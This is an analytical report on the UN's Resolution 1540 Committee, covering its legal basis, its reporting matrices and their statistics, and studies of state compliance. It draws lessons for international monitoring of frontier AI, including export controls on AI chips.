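# The UN's Resolution 1540 Committee and its lessons for international monitoring of advanced AI

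## What Resolution 1540 requires and what its Committee may do

The United Nations Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004. It obliges every UN member state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of non-state actors, meaning people or groups that do not act under the lawful authority of a state. To follow how governments carry out the resolution, the Council set up the 1540 Committee, made up of the Council's fifteen members. The Committee collects governments' own reports, encourages governments to review one another's measures voluntarily, and passes requests for help to states and organisations that offer it. It does not grade governments, and it cannot inspect ports or laboratories or impose penalties. More than twenty years of reports, statistics, interviews and Council debates now provide evidence of how much such a body can change.

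### Why the Council acted

Resolution 1540 came out of the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. About two weeks after the attacks, the Security Council passed Resolution 1373, which ordered all states to make financing terrorism a crime and to deny terrorists shelter. The Council also noted a close connection between terrorism and the illegal movement of nuclear, chemical and biological materials, though that connection was still mostly a fear.

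The case of A. Q. Khan gave it more substance. On 4 February 2004 Khan, whom Pakistanis honoured as the father of their nuclear bomb, admitted on television that over two decades he had secretly helped North Korea, Libya and Iran towards nuclear weapons. Pakistan's president pardoned him shortly afterwards. The Arms Control Association's *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets* estimates that his network reached into about half a dozen countries. Diplomats had begun work on a Council text some months earlier, but the confession showed them a trade in weapons technology that ran through middlemen and private firms. The Stimson Center (2024), a Washington research institute, names the attacks and Khan's exposure as the shocks that made the resolution possible.

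The treaties of the time largely did not cover this kind of trade. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention bind only the states that join them, and Pakistan, India and Israel had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The three treaties also deal mainly with what governments do, although the Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to prohibit private persons from doing what it prohibits states from doing. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004), in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a legal briefing for Chatham House, still judged that the treaties together did not deal adequately with private activity, or with missiles and other means of delivery.

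### What Chapter VII adds

The Council adopted the resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which governs threats to the peace. A new treaty would have taken years and bound only the states that signed it, whereas Council decisions under Chapter VII bind all member states and, under Article 103, take priority over their other international obligations. Article 39 lets the Council determine that a threat to the peace exists. It may then order measures short of force, such as economic sanctions, under Article 41, or military action under Article 42. The Council therefore began the resolution by affirming that the spread of these weapons "constitutes a threat to international peace and security", which gave it the legal basis to impose duties on governments that had never agreed to them.

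Pakistan, then an elected member of the Council, feared that the same legal basis could be used to justify force against a state that fell behind on its obligations. British diplomats answered that any enforcement would need a new Council decision. At the request of China and others, negotiators had already dropped an early draft clause on forcibly stopping ships with suspect cargoes. In the final text, the Council stated only that it intended to monitor implementation closely and to take further decisions if needed. The resolution is binding, but the Council has never attached an automatic consequence to breaking it. Several governments, including Pakistan, also disliked having fifteen states make law for all the others, though Pakistan voted in favour in the end.

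### Three duties

The first three operative paragraphs of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* each begin with the verb "Decides", which the Council uses when it intends to bind member states.

Paragraph 1 bars states from giving any form of support to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, move or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. A government can meet this duty without passing a law.

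Paragraph 2 further requires states to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" that prohibit any non-state actor from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using such weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices, helpers and financiers. A country whose criminal code punishes murder and smuggling but does not prohibit possessing a biological weapon has not met this requirement.

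Paragraph 3 covers the materials and equipment from which someone could build a weapon, and it is the most demanding of the three in money and staff. States must:

- account for such items and secure them, whether in production, use, storage or transport, which means knowing what each facility holds and noticing when some of it goes missing;
- protect them physically;
- run border controls and police work able to detect and stop illicit trafficking and brokering;
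- control exports, including goods that merely pass through a port or change ships there, along with the financing and transport of such trade and the identity of the final user, and set criminal or civil penalties for violations.

Paragraph 2 concerns only non-state actors, but the controls in paragraph 3 must cover the items whether a ministry, a factory or a terrorist group holds them, as Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst point out. This matters in a case like Khan's, because his customers were governments. The resolution also covers firms that have nothing to do with terrorism. For example, a company that transports chemical weapons without its government's authorisation counts as a non-state actor under the resolution's definition.

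Richard Cupitt, one of the Committee's experts from 2005 to 2012, counted more than 200 separate obligations for each state in the Arms Control Association's *Nearly at the Brink*, though he conceded that the total depends on how one divides the text. But the Council left much undefined, including the words "appropriate" and "effective". It described the materials to be controlled as those covered by "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" or included on national control lists, and it only called on states to draw up such lists when necessary. The best lists in 2004 belonged to small groups of exporting states. One of them, the Australia Group, had little more than 30 members and listed items such as corrosion-resistant reactor vessels, which makers of nerve agents need and ordinary chemical plants may need too. Pakistan argued that nobody could impose a closed group's list on outsiders.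 Two governments can therefore both have an export-control law, as paragraph 3 requires, but control quite different goods.

The Council used weaker language for reporting. In paragraph 4 it "calls upon" states to present a first report within six months, by 28 October 2004, on the steps they had taken or intended to take. According to the 1540 Committee's *Guidelines for Reporting*, there is no prescribed template, and governments decide on the format and contents. A UN Security Council (2023) fact sheet describes these reports as "mandated", but the 2004 text does not support that description. A government that enforces good controls therefore meets its binding duties even if it never writes to the Committee, while reporting without enforcement does not meet them.

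### The Committee and its experts

The Committee has the same fifteen members as the Security Council, five of them permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten elected by the General Assembly for two-year terms. It works by consensus, so any member can hold up a decision. For much routine business it uses a no-objection procedure, in which a proposal passes if no member objects before a deadline. An elected member usually chairs the Committee, as Panama did in 2025. Its four working groups cover monitoring and national implementation, assistance, cooperation with international organisations, and transparency and media outreach.

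A small Group of Experts does the technical work. The first experts started in February 2005. The group had up to eight posts at first, and the Council raised the number to nine in June 2012, but the posts have seldom all been filled for long. The experts gather what governments have reported, keep the Committee's table on each state (the matrix), speak at workshops and advise officials who ask for help. What's In Blue's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing from an organisation that follows the Council, notes that Committee members must approve the experts' proposals by the same no-objection procedure.

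Council members disagreed from the start about what the Committee was for. Pakistan expected it to "merely collate and submit" what states sent in. Russia expected it to analyse this material as well. British diplomats saw it as "the heart of a cooperative approach", a place to compare experience and find out which states needed help. The British model had a precedent in the Counter-Terrorism Committee, which the Council set up under Resolution 1373. That committee's first chairman, Jeremy Greenstock, avoided condemning governments that did not meet the resolution's requirements and tried to match them with advisers.

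The cooperative view won, slowly, through the renewals of the mandate. An early proposal would have given the Committee only six months of life.

| Resolution | Date | Length of mandate |
|---|---|---|
| 1540 | April 2004 | up to two years |
| 1673 | April 2006 | two years |
| 1810 | April 2008 | three years |
| 1977 | April 2011 | ten years |
| 2572 | April 2021 | to 28 February 2022 |
| 2663 | November 2022 | to 30 November 2032 |

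Another short extension covered the months between the last two mandates. Cupitt observed that the short early mandates implied that other international organisations could ignore the Committee and wait for it to expire. The ten-year mandate of 2011 removed that impression and gave the Committee more work. By then it had more than a dozen tasks besides monitoring, including assistance matchmaking (passing requests for help to possible donors), visits to countries for closer discussion, help with national action plans, and periodic comprehensive reviews of all states' progress. The next review is due by December 2027.

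### What the Council withheld

None of these renewals gave the Committee the powers people usually associate with a monitoring body. In 2005 a bipartisan US congressional task force on the United Nations asked what standards the Committee would use to evaluate states, how hard it would press them, and whether seven experts could do the job. Seven years later Cupitt answered that the Committee used no standards, pressed states very little, and could not do the job with seven experts.

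The Committee has no mandate to set standards for export-control laws or laboratory security, though it has moved slightly in that direction. At its annual briefing on the Committee in March 2026, the Council heard that the Committee had published its first technical reference guide, on national export controls, almost twenty-two years after it was set up. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office, describes the guide as voluntary.

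The Committee also does not judge compliance. Its matrix records whether a measure exists, but not how well it works. Nor does the Committee check a government's statements against evidence that the government does not control. The experts may look beyond a state's own report, but, at least in Cupitt's time, only at what the state had made public, such as laws in its official gazette, or had reported to another international organisation. The resolution gives them no right to enter a facility. Even if a government ignored the resolution altogether, the Committee could not fine it, suspend it or restrict its trade. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst concluded in 2004 that the Committee's only recourse would be to report to the Council.

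They did expect that the Committee could at least draw attention to governments that refused to cooperate. It has been reluctant to do even that. Its reports to the Council up to 2012 gave global figures, such as the number of states that prohibit the production of a given weapon, and deliberately did not single out states or regions. Thomas Wuchte, who coordinated American policy on the resolution from 2006 to 2012, recalls in *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* (2024) that some governments stayed wary for years of a tool for "naming and shaming" countries that lacked the means to comply. He thinks the restraint was right, and that the Committee won broad backing because it was a facilitator and not an enforcer.

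The Committee's restraint may well have won the resolution support. Governments rarely dispute its legitimacy now, and many that objected to its origins have since voted for texts that endorse it. It is harder to establish whether the same restraint got them to lock up pathogens or search containers, since a government has little reason to resist a body that asks so little of it. Cupitt was more favourable, and saw the many measures that states had adopted without coercion as a sign of legitimate governance. His reading depends on the resolution having caused those measures and on officials applying them.

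### Four levels of change

The Committee's own comprehensive review, which the International Peace Institute (2012) quotes, put the second of these conditions this way: "effective implementation means enforcing the law, not just adopting it". A monitoring body of this kind might have effects at four levels. It might get governments to report, to legislate, and to enforce their laws through licences, inspections and prosecutions, which might make it harder for the people the resolution is meant to stop to obtain the dangerous item. Each level is harder to observe from New York than the one before it, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next. A state that reports and legislates but does not enforce its laws has achieved only paper compliance.

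Malaysia's comprehensive law on strategic exports took effect almost seven years after Resolution 1540 was adopted. In 2003 and 2004 authorities intercepted a large shipment of parts for gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, which Khan's network had sent to Libya. According to NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, Khan's closest aide, B. S. A. Tahir, worked out of Malaysia, and a company there supplied aluminium rotors. Malaysia had some export rules but no comprehensive law on goods of this kind. MITI, the Malaysian trade ministry, states that the cabinet agreed on 5 October 2005 to have one drafted, because Resolution 1540 required it and the existing framework was not sufficient. The government published the Strategic Trade Act on 10 June 2010 and applied it from 1 April 2011, according to MASSA's *The Strategic Trade Act (STA) 2010*, a Malaysian guide to the law.

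If Malaysia wrote to the Committee to describe the gap in its law, that would be a change in reporting. The Act and its penalties are changes in legislation. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Malaysia Finally Adopts National Export Controls* lists the penalties as at least five years in prison and, where a violation leads to deaths, possibly execution. Severe penalties do not show that a law is enforced. Evidence of enforcement would include officials refusing permits, opening containers and taking exporters to court.

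Even if Malaysian officials applied the Act perfectly, someone like Tahir could place the order in a neighbouring country. Malaysia was only the second member of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) to pass such a law, and UNODA reports that six of the eleven members had one by 2026. How much the Act restricts access therefore depends partly on the other five.

Even the resolution's role in producing Malaysia's statute is less certain than the ministry's account suggests. The interception had embarrassed Malaysia before the Council voted, so the government already had its own reasons to tighten the rules. It is harder still to establish whether the resolution has kept such weapons from non-state actors. Wuchte suggests that their apparent absence from non-state hands over twenty years is the best measure of success. But these weapons are difficult to build, intelligence services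 and police were hunting the same people, and nobody knows how many attempts there would have been without the resolution, so the absence is weak evidence that the resolution worked.

### Why the case matters for AI

People who want an international body to monitor frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, face a similar choice of tools. Governments are likely to accept reporting and offers of help sooner than inspectors, and the Committee has a longer record than most bodies of what those milder tools achieve on their own. The two subjects have also begun to overlap. In July 2025 the Malaysian government began to require a permit for every export, transshipment and transit of high-performance AI chips of American origin, as the regulatory news service MLex reported in *Malaysia requires permit for export, transshipment, transit of US-made AI chips* (2025). Such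 chips are the main physical component of compute, the hardware and computing time that developers use to train and run AI models. The government did not need a new law because it could use a clause of the Strategic Trade Act 2010.

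## What the national reports and the Committee's records show

The 1540 Committee keeps a file on every UN member. Since 2005 its experts have compiled these files from government submissions and their own research. The Committee drew totals from the files for its reviews of 2008, 2011, 2016 and 2022, and the totals rose each time. Some of the rise came from changes in national law, and some only from changes in what the files recorded. Separating the two requires knowing how the experts turn a ministry's report into an entry in the files.

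### From ministry to matrix

No single ministry holds all the information the Committee asks for. Customs officers know about exports, health or agriculture officials supervise laboratories, and prosecutors know the criminal code. An official, usually in the foreign ministry, has to gather their answers into one document. The Council fixed no format, so reports can range from an article-by-article list of statutes to a page of assurances. Some governments have had help with their reports. In April 2015 experts from the Committee and a UN regional disarmament centre spent four days in Lusaka helping Zambian officials draft theirs, according to the 1540 Committee's *Review of the status of implementation of UN SC resolution 1540 (2004)* (2016).

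The Group of Experts then transfers the contents to the state's matrix, a form that is the same for all 193 states. Its rows are obligations, such as prohibiting possession or accounting for material in storage, and it has separate columns for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. For each weapon type, the experts look for a legal framework and an enforcement measure, such as a criminal penalty. A law like Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act could fill the boxes for export legislation, licensing and control lists, and its prison terms would count as enforcement.

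In 2016 the Committee counted 332 boxes per state under paragraphs 2 and 3 of the resolution. Its totals imply that 78 of them concerned bans on the weapons, 98 the accounting, securing and physical protection of materials, and 156 border and export controls. Because every box counts equally, border and export controls weigh twice as much in the total as the bans.

The experts can leave a box blank or enter one of three marks, which the 1540 Committee's *1540 Matrices*, a page on its website, defines as follows:

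- An X means that the Committee considers the state to have taken a relevant step, or that the state has cited a legal basis for one. It does not mean that the state has met the obligation in full.
- A question mark means that the law or other measure cited may be incomplete or not directly relevant.
- "NA" means that the box does not apply, because the state has specified in a legally binding instrument that it has no such materials or facilities.
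- A blank means that the experts lack the information to enter an X or a question mark.

A blank can therefore stand for a country that has no law, or for a country whose law nobody has sent in or found.

When the experts finish a draft matrix, the Committee's working group on monitoring reviews it and the Committee sends it to the government for comment. The Committee approves the matrix once it and the government agree on the contents, and publishes it if the state consents. For the 2016 review, the experts updated the matrices in 2014 and 2015, and the Committee published them in December 2015 and April 2016. By the end of 2016, the Committee had published 192 matrices and was still considering one. Governments rarely block publication, then, but each sees its own matrix first and can dispute the contents.

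A state's matrix can have filled boxes even if its government has never reported to the 1540 Committee. By 2011 the Committee's experts had prepared matrices for all the states that had not reported and had sent them out for review, hoping that correcting a draft would be easier than starting from nothing. The Committee's *Report of the Committee established pursuant to Security Council resolution 1540 (2004)* (2011) describes this as a way to encourage first reports.

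### Why the Committee publishes only aggregate totals

The Committee totals the X marks for the world, for each weapon type and, by 2016, for the UN's regional groups. It does not total them for individual states or give states a score or rank, though anyone can count the marks in a published matrix.

Some of the reluctance is political. The Committee describes the matrices as "not a tool for measuring compliance", and a total beside a country's name would look much like a grade. When the Council extended the mandate in February 2022, Russia warned against letting the Committee become "an invigilator, controller or judge", according to Security Council Report's *November 2022 Monthly Forecast* (2022). Since the Committee works by consensus, one objection is enough to stop a ranking.

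There is also a good technical reason not to rank states. The Committee acknowledged in 2016 that the matrix takes no account of a state's industry or its place in world trade. One UN regional group then had about 500 civil nuclear facilities and another had four, yet the Committee divided its global total by 64,076, which is 332 boxes for each of 193 states. A country with no reactor and no chemical plant thus had the same denominator as Germany. Its low count might reflect neglect, or it might have little to control. A league table built on these numbers would be unfair to many small states, but without one, governments with poor records avoid being publicly ranked last.

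### Who has reported

The count of first reports covers the first of the four levels of change.

| Date | States that had sent a first report | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| April 2006 | 129 | 62 |
| Mid-2008 | 155 | 37 |
| April 2011 | 168 | 24 |
| April 2016 | 176 | 17 |
| March 2022 | 185 | 8 |
| November 2025 | 185 | 8 |

The Council had only called on states to report, so 129 reports in two years was a strong response, even though most states missed the six-month deadline. Progress then slowed. In April 2010, 28 states had still not reported. The Committee's chair invited them to a meeting, offered help with drafting and asked them to explain the delay, and twelve came. The number of states without a report rose by one when South Sudan joined the UN in July 2011, then fell to 17 over the next five years. Of those 17, thirteen were in Africa, three in the Asia-Pacific group and one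 in Latin America and the Caribbean. That distribution fits a shortage of staff better than a refusal on principle, although low interest would produce much the same pattern.

Mozambique's first report brought the number of states that had reported to 185 in March 2022, according to a United Nations summary of a Council meeting. The 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council* (2022) gave the same total that November, as did its *Briefing to the Security Council* (2025) in November 2025, two months after the Committee had again written to the eight states that had not reported. Security Council Report (2026), the organisation that publishes What's In Blue, still counted 185 in March 2026.

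By April 2016 the Committee had received 430 reports of all kinds. Governments sent 331 of them (77 per cent) between 2004 and 2008, 19 from 2009 to April 2011, and 80 in the next five years, when the Committee was visiting more countries. Many states had only an early report on file, and a report from 2005 doesn't cover laws passed since then.

Of the 185 states that had reported by the 2022 review, 61 had done so once, 28 twice and 96 more often. Only 75 had reported since 2016, and the other 110 had sent nothing for about six years. At the previous review, in 2016, 63 states had reported only once, and nine more states reported for the first time by 2022. If the two counts are comparable, at most eleven of the 63 reported again in that period. Most of the 75 states that reported after 2016 must then have already reported more than once before.

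The later evidence is limited but consistent with this. The 1540 Committee's *What's New?*, a log of additions to its website, lists one new item under national reports for 2025, additional information from Laos. The Committee may have received more, since it posts reports only with the state's consent. The number of voluntary action plans, in which governments set out what they mean to do next, has also levelled off. The Committee had received 46 by November 2022 and 48 by November 2025.

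Almost every government has written to the Committee, but well under half kept it informed between 2016 and 2022. The figure of 185, which the chair repeats to the Council every year, includes governments that have written only once.

### How the experts make up for missing reports

Few new reports were coming in. According to the 1540 Committee's *Review of the implementation of resolution 1540 (2004) for 2015* (2015), the experts therefore "must increasingly rely on searches for official published information".

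The experts' searches have improved the files in one respect, since a state's record no longer depends on whether an official in its foreign ministry finds time to write. But they do not verify the record against independent evidence, because nearly everything the experts consult comes from the same government. A country's total can rise because its parliament has acted or because an expert has found an old decree, so a higher total does not necessarily reflect a change in the country. Governments are presumably easier to credit with measures if they publish their laws online in a language the experts read.

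The figures for 2009 to 2011 suggest how large this effect can be. The Committee reported that the number of states with a legal framework on the manufacture and production of nuclear materials had risen from 71 in 2009 to more than 120 in 2011. It received 19 reports over roughly the same period. Even if each report came from a different state and announced a new nuclear law, about thirty states would have gained a legal framework in the Committee's records without submitting a report. Some of them may have passed new laws that the experts then found. But it seems more likely that the experts were finding laws already in force than that dozens of parliaments legislated on the same subject within two years.

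In 2016 the Committee explained that some of the newly recorded measures came from laws adopted after 2010 and others from earlier laws that its previous matrices had missed. It did not give the proportions.

Corrections also lowered some counts. Between 2011 and 2016, the number of states with a recorded legal framework for accounting for biological materials in production fell from 62 to 52, and the number with controls on brokers of nuclear items fell from 74 to 65. The Committee attributed the biological decrease to a better understanding of the laws concerned, which turned out to apply more narrowly than the experts had thought.

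### What the totals show

The first comprehensive review, in 2009, contributed less to the series than its name suggests. It centred on a three-day open meeting at which governments described their own efforts. Its agenda included assessing the resolution's impact, "including through measures taken after its adoption", but the totals do not clearly separate those measures from earlier ones. The comparable numbers come from the Committee's 2008 and 2011 periodic reports and the later reviews.

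On those numbers, the average state had 93 filled boxes in 2008, 134 in 2011 and 159 in 2016. The 2011 figure comes from the 2016 review, but the Committee's 2011 report gave an average of 128. That six-box difference is about a quarter of the 25-box increase the Committee reported from 2011 to 2016, so the starting point of the comparison is uncertain by a meaningful amount.

Even so, the number of filled boxes clearly rose. In 2008, 63 states had 30 or fewer filled boxes, and by 2011 only 21 did. The number of states with more than 300 filled boxes rose from nine in 2011 to 17 in 2016. Over those five years, states that started low gained about 12 percentage points on average, compared with about 4 for states that started high and had fewer boxes left to fill. By 2016, states worldwide had filled 48 per cent of their boxes. The share was 28 per cent in Africa, 39 per cent in Latin America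 and the Caribbean, 41 per cent in Asia-Pacific, 80 per cent in Eastern Europe and 85 per cent in the group of Western European and other states.

Africa and Eastern Europe rose fastest, by 10 points each. The Committee remarked that the African gain "corresponded with" its closer engagement with African governments and the African Union. Visits may have prompted officials to draft laws, but they may also have helped the experts learn of laws that already existed. Either would raise the count, so the correlation does not show which happened.

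The final figures for 2022 show the same ranking of obligations as before, with a wide gap between the bans and the controls.

| Obligation | Share of possible measures recorded, 2016 | Share recorded, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 1: no support for non-state actors | 72% | 79% |
| Paragraph 2: prohibitions | 66% | 77% |
| Paragraph 3 (a) and (b): accounting for, securing and protecting materials | 42% | 40% |
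| Paragraph 3 (c) and (d): border and export controls | 43% | 51% |
| Nuclear weapons | 51% | 61% |
| Chemical weapons | 50% | 58% |
| Biological weapons | 42% | 50% |

The two columns are not strictly comparable, because the Committee revised the form in 2017 to cut the number of boxes, but the gap between obligations is too wide for the revision to explain. A parliament can easily make possession of a nerve agent a crime, and many had already done so under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Tracking and securing what each laboratory holds takes inspectors and money every year. The recorded share for that task did not grow between 2016 and 2022 and may have fallen. This is an uncomfortable result for a resolution meant to keep materials out of the wrong hands, though a stricter reading of old laws may account for some of it, as it did for biological materials in 2016.

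Biological weapons come last in both years. The 1540 Committee's *2016 Comprehensive Review* (2016), a background paper for that year's consultations, points to a lack of binding international rules on biological security compared with the nuclear and chemical fields. States that join the Chemical Weapons Convention must make declarations, and those with nuclear safeguards agreements must account for their material. Meeting these requirements also fills boxes in the matrix, but no equally strong requirement exists for pathogens.

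### Six more boxes

Suppose that a state had 100 filled boxes in 2016 and 106 in 2022. Its parliament passed one law between those years, on dangerous pathogens, and the experts filled two boxes for it. They filled three more for a 1998 customs act that they found in the official gazette and that the state's only report had not mentioned. The sixth came from a new form, which split a single line for two related duties into two, so a statute that had filled one box now filled two.

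Only two of the six new marks reflect anything the state did after 2016. The Committee's total would be the same if parliament had passed six separate reforms or none. Those two marks would not show that Resolution 1540 prompted the law either, since an outbreak or another treaty could equally have done so.

Revising the form can also change a state's percentage without changing its count. The 2017 revision reduced the total number of boxes. If it had removed 20 boxes that were blank for this state, the original 100 marks would have gone from 30 per cent of 332 boxes to 32 per cent of 312, which would look like progress although the country had done nothing new.

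In its 2022 review, the Committee put the global increase since 2016 at about 6 per cent, which could mean either a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. If the state above went from 100 to 106 of the 332 boxes, its relative increase would be 6 per cent, but its share of all boxes would rise by less than two percentage points. Globally, the average state would have gained about ten boxes if the 6 per cent is relative and about twenty if it is in percentage points.

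In its earlier review, in 2016, the Committee reported an "absolute overall increase of approximately 7 per cent" over 2011. The average state had gone from 134 of 330 boxes (41 per cent) to 159 of 332 (48 per cent). That is an increase of seven percentage points, or about 18 per cent in relative terms.

The shares for 2022 also fit the reading that the reported 6 per cent rise is in percentage points. Weighting the 77, 40 and 51 per cent for paragraphs 2 and 3 by the 78, 98 and 156 boxes of the 2016 form gives an overall share of about 54 per cent, six points above the 48 per cent of 2016. A relative rise of 6 per cent would have brought the share to only 51 per cent. The reported figure is therefore almost certainly in percentage points, and the relative increase was about 13 per cent. The shares for the three weapon types average 56 per cent rather than 54, perhaps because the new form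 gives the obligations different weights, but that is even further from 51.

So the global increase was larger than "6 per cent" might suggest. How much of it came from new laws is unknown, for the reasons shown in the example of the imaginary state.

### What a filled box cannot show

Paragraph 1 has the highest score in the 2022 figures, 79 per cent. The score is based on what states declare, as the 2016 review shows. In that review, the Committee found that 139 states had "explicitly expressed their commitment" to giving non-state actors no support. A government can make this declaration in one sentence, and the experts cannot tell a false assurance, such as Syria's, from an honest one.

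A mark for one of the prohibitions usually rests on a real law, but that law may not match what the resolution requires. Many states rely on counter-terrorism statutes, which generally require proof that the offender had a terrorist purpose. Resolution 1540 has no such condition. A broker who ships centrifuge parts purely for profit, as Khan's suppliers did, could fall outside such a statute. The Committee noted in 2016 that even states with legislation for all the relevant conventions often failed to cover everything in paragraph 2. Between 2011 and 2016, the number of states with a recorded measure against financing illicit nuclear trade rose from 33 to 109, mainly because of laws on terrorist financing and money laundering. Few states had a law written for the financing of weapons proliferation.

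Other entries in the Committee's records reflect a different regime. In 2016, 179 states had a legal framework for accounting for nuclear material in production, by far the best result for any duty to secure materials. Most of these entries came from agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects civil nuclear sites. Those agreements rest on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is decades older than the resolution. Biological materials had no such system, and only 50 states had a recorded legal measure for their physical protection.

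In the enforcement column, the experts largely credit the existence of penalties, and the matrix has no box for the number of licences refused, shipments stopped or cases tried. The column also had fewer marks than the legal column for almost every duty. For the manufacture of nuclear weapons, for example, 146 states had a prohibition and 117 had an enforcement measure. The 1540 Committee (2016), in a briefing by its chair to member states, named slower progress on enforcement as one of the main challenges.

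Equipment raises a similar problem. The Committee recorded technical support for border authorities in relation to nuclear materials in 99 states. This support consisted mainly of detection equipment, especially radiation scanners, and a UN customs software system. A port is better off with a scanner than without one, but only a visitor could find out whether anyone switches it on or knows what to do when the alarm sounds, and the Committee visits only by invitation.

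The official record is therefore strong on reporting and fairly strong on legislation. On enforcement, it shows whether the legal basis exists but contains almost nothing on whether smugglers would now find it harder to obtain the items they seek. Even on legislation, it may be most useful for showing where laws are still absent after two decades of searching. An X can mean several things, but if a box is still blank after the experts have searched the gazettes and invited the government to correct them, there is most likely no such law.

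### The update for 2027

The Committee is preparing its next set of figures. In October 2025, its chair told an open briefing that the Committee and its experts would begin updating the information on each state in 2026, and asked governments to send new material as soon as possible (1540 Committee, 2025). The Committee published the working method for its 2027 review that December.

If states keep reporting at the pace of recent years, much of the work will again fall to the experts. With all nine posts filled, each expert would have about 21 states to cover. UNODA's *1540er* (2026) reports that Council members pressed for the group's vacancies to be filled when they discussed the review in March 2026. Judging by previous updates, a smaller group would find fewer old laws and have less time to reread the doubtful ones, so the global share could stall or fall even if nothing changed in the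 countries themselves.

The Committee could avoid some of this confusion with little extra work by publishing, next to the total, how many of the new marks are based on laws adopted since the last review. The experts often have the legal reference when they fill in a box, and it normally includes the law's year.

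## Statistical studies of which states complied

The Committee's totals show that some governments did much more than others, but not why. Political scientists have compared countries statistically to find traits that go along with high scores, such as reliable courts or diligent neighbours. Their studies give a rough picture of which states complied, but are much weaker evidence that the resolution made any of them comply.

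### Courts and neighbours

The most detailed study is a doctoral dissertation, *Nonproliferation Regime Compliance* (Conroy 2017). Conroy expected that governments with independent courts and enforceable contracts at home would also keep their international commitments, and that governments would follow their neighbours' example. The political scientist Beth Simmons had earlier found both patterns in states' compliance with International Monetary Fund rules.

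Conroy measured compliance using two scores from the 2012 and 2014 editions of NTI's Nuclear Materials Security Index, both on a scale from 0 to 100. One was a country's overall score. The other was its score on the index's Resolution 1540 item, which combines a state's reporting with the extent of its implementation. Neither directly measures enforcement, which he considered the key test of success but too hard to measure.

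He used three predictors. He measured the rule of law with a World Bank indicator, on a scale from 0 to 5, that combines perceptions of courts, police, contract enforcement and crime, and he measured political competition with a score from the Polity IV dataset. The third predictor was the average compliance score of the country's region. He then fitted a linear regression, an equation that multiplies each predictor by a coefficient and adds the results to a constant.

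| | Overall index | Resolution 1540 score |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of law | 13.8 | 9.3 |
| Political competition | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.09 (not significant) |
| Regional average | −29.8 | 0.89 |
| Constant | 39.5 | −13.6 |
| Share of variation explained | 52% | 64% |

The main result is that countries one point higher on the five-point rule-of-law scale, about one standard deviation, scored about nine points higher on Resolution 1540 and fourteen points higher on the overall index. The fourteen-point difference is partly circular, because NTI counts corruption, political stability and the quality of the bureaucracy in its overall score. The nine-point difference is less circular, but part of it may arise because outsiders can more easily find the laws of well-run states.

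Conroy repeated the analysis with two other measures. A one-standard-deviation difference on Transparency International's index of perceived corruption again corresponded to a difference of about nine points on the 1540 score. The second measure was based on how much of their money people keep in savings and similar accounts rather than in cash. Its coefficient was 4.4 with a standard error of 6.1, so the effect could not be distinguished from zero, and the test covered only 115 countries.

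A deeper problem with the regional result is that each regional average is calculated from the scores Conroy wanted to predict, including the country's own. Suppose two countries in one region score 20 and 40, and two in another score 60 and 80. Regressing these scores on the regional averages, 30 and 70, gives a coefficient of exactly 1, whether or not neighbours influence each other. Conroy's three models of the 1540 score have regional coefficients of 0.89, 0.92 and 1.11, about the 1 that the arithmetic alone would produce.

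Some of the printed figures also look wrong. The regional coefficient of −29.8 for the overall index would mean that countries in better regions score worse, but Conroy reports the opposite. He describes political competition as running from 1 to 5 but gives it a mean of 0.34, which is below the scale's minimum. Polity marks countries in upheaval with large negative codes, and these probably stayed in his data, so his finding that competition hardly matters is not very reliable.

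He also counted each country twice, once for 2012 and once for 2014. His three regional tables list 92 countries and territories, and the 1540 score changed between the two years for only one of them, Taiwan. The second year adds almost no information but can make the estimates look more precise than they are.

### Argentina, South Africa and Malaysia

Conroy then examined three countries more closely. He started from a list of 84 states that matter most for the resolution because of their past or present weapons programmes or their role in shipping, and chose one from each third of the rule-of-law ranking, without regard to its compliance score. His coefficients and data for 2014 give the following predictions.

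| Country | Rule of law (0 to 5) | Regional average | Predicted 1540 score | Actual 1540 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 1.56 | 60 | 55 | 92 |
| South Africa | 2.67 | 25 | 33 | 100 |
| Malaysia | 3.14 | 54 | 64 | 40 |

Malaysia had the best rule-of-law score of the three and the worst 1540 score. Conroy concluded that the rule of law probably matters less in individual cases than his regressions had suggested. But the equation explains only 64 per cent of the variation, so its typical error is about 19 points. Malaysia's gap of 24 points is fairly ordinary, but South Africa's gap of 67 is extreme. Three countries are too few to overturn an average pattern across some 180, though they show how poorly that pattern predicts a single government's score.

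Conroy suggested that Argentina may have matched Brazil, its former nuclear rival and now a major trading partner, which scored 100, and that South Africa may have wanted to avoid controversy after the isolation of the apartheid years. For Malaysia, he removed Australia, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea from the regional average, which brought it closer to Malaysia's score, but his equation would still predict 58. Changing which countries count as a region after seeing the result also lets a researcher explain almost any result.

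For Malaysia, missing information may be a simpler explanation. Its score was 40 in both years, although its Strategic Trade Act had applied since April 2011. *The UN Security Council Resolution 1540* (Gibson and Shirazyan 2012), a study by two Stanford Law School researchers, used matrices that the Committee had approved in late 2010 and found no completed matrix for eight countries, including Malaysia. NTI's scorers probably relied on the Committee's records, so they may have had little information about Malaysia.

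### An independent ranking

The Committee will not rank states, but the Institute for Science and International Security has ranked them every two years since 2017. Its Peddling Peril Index covers trade controls in 200 countries, territories and other entities. *The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2024) uses 104 indicators and has a maximum score of 1,300 points.

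| Area | Maximum points | World average |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | 200 | 63% |
| International commitments | 100 | 58% |
| Ability to monitor and detect trade | 200 | 54% |
| Enforcement | 400 | 42% |
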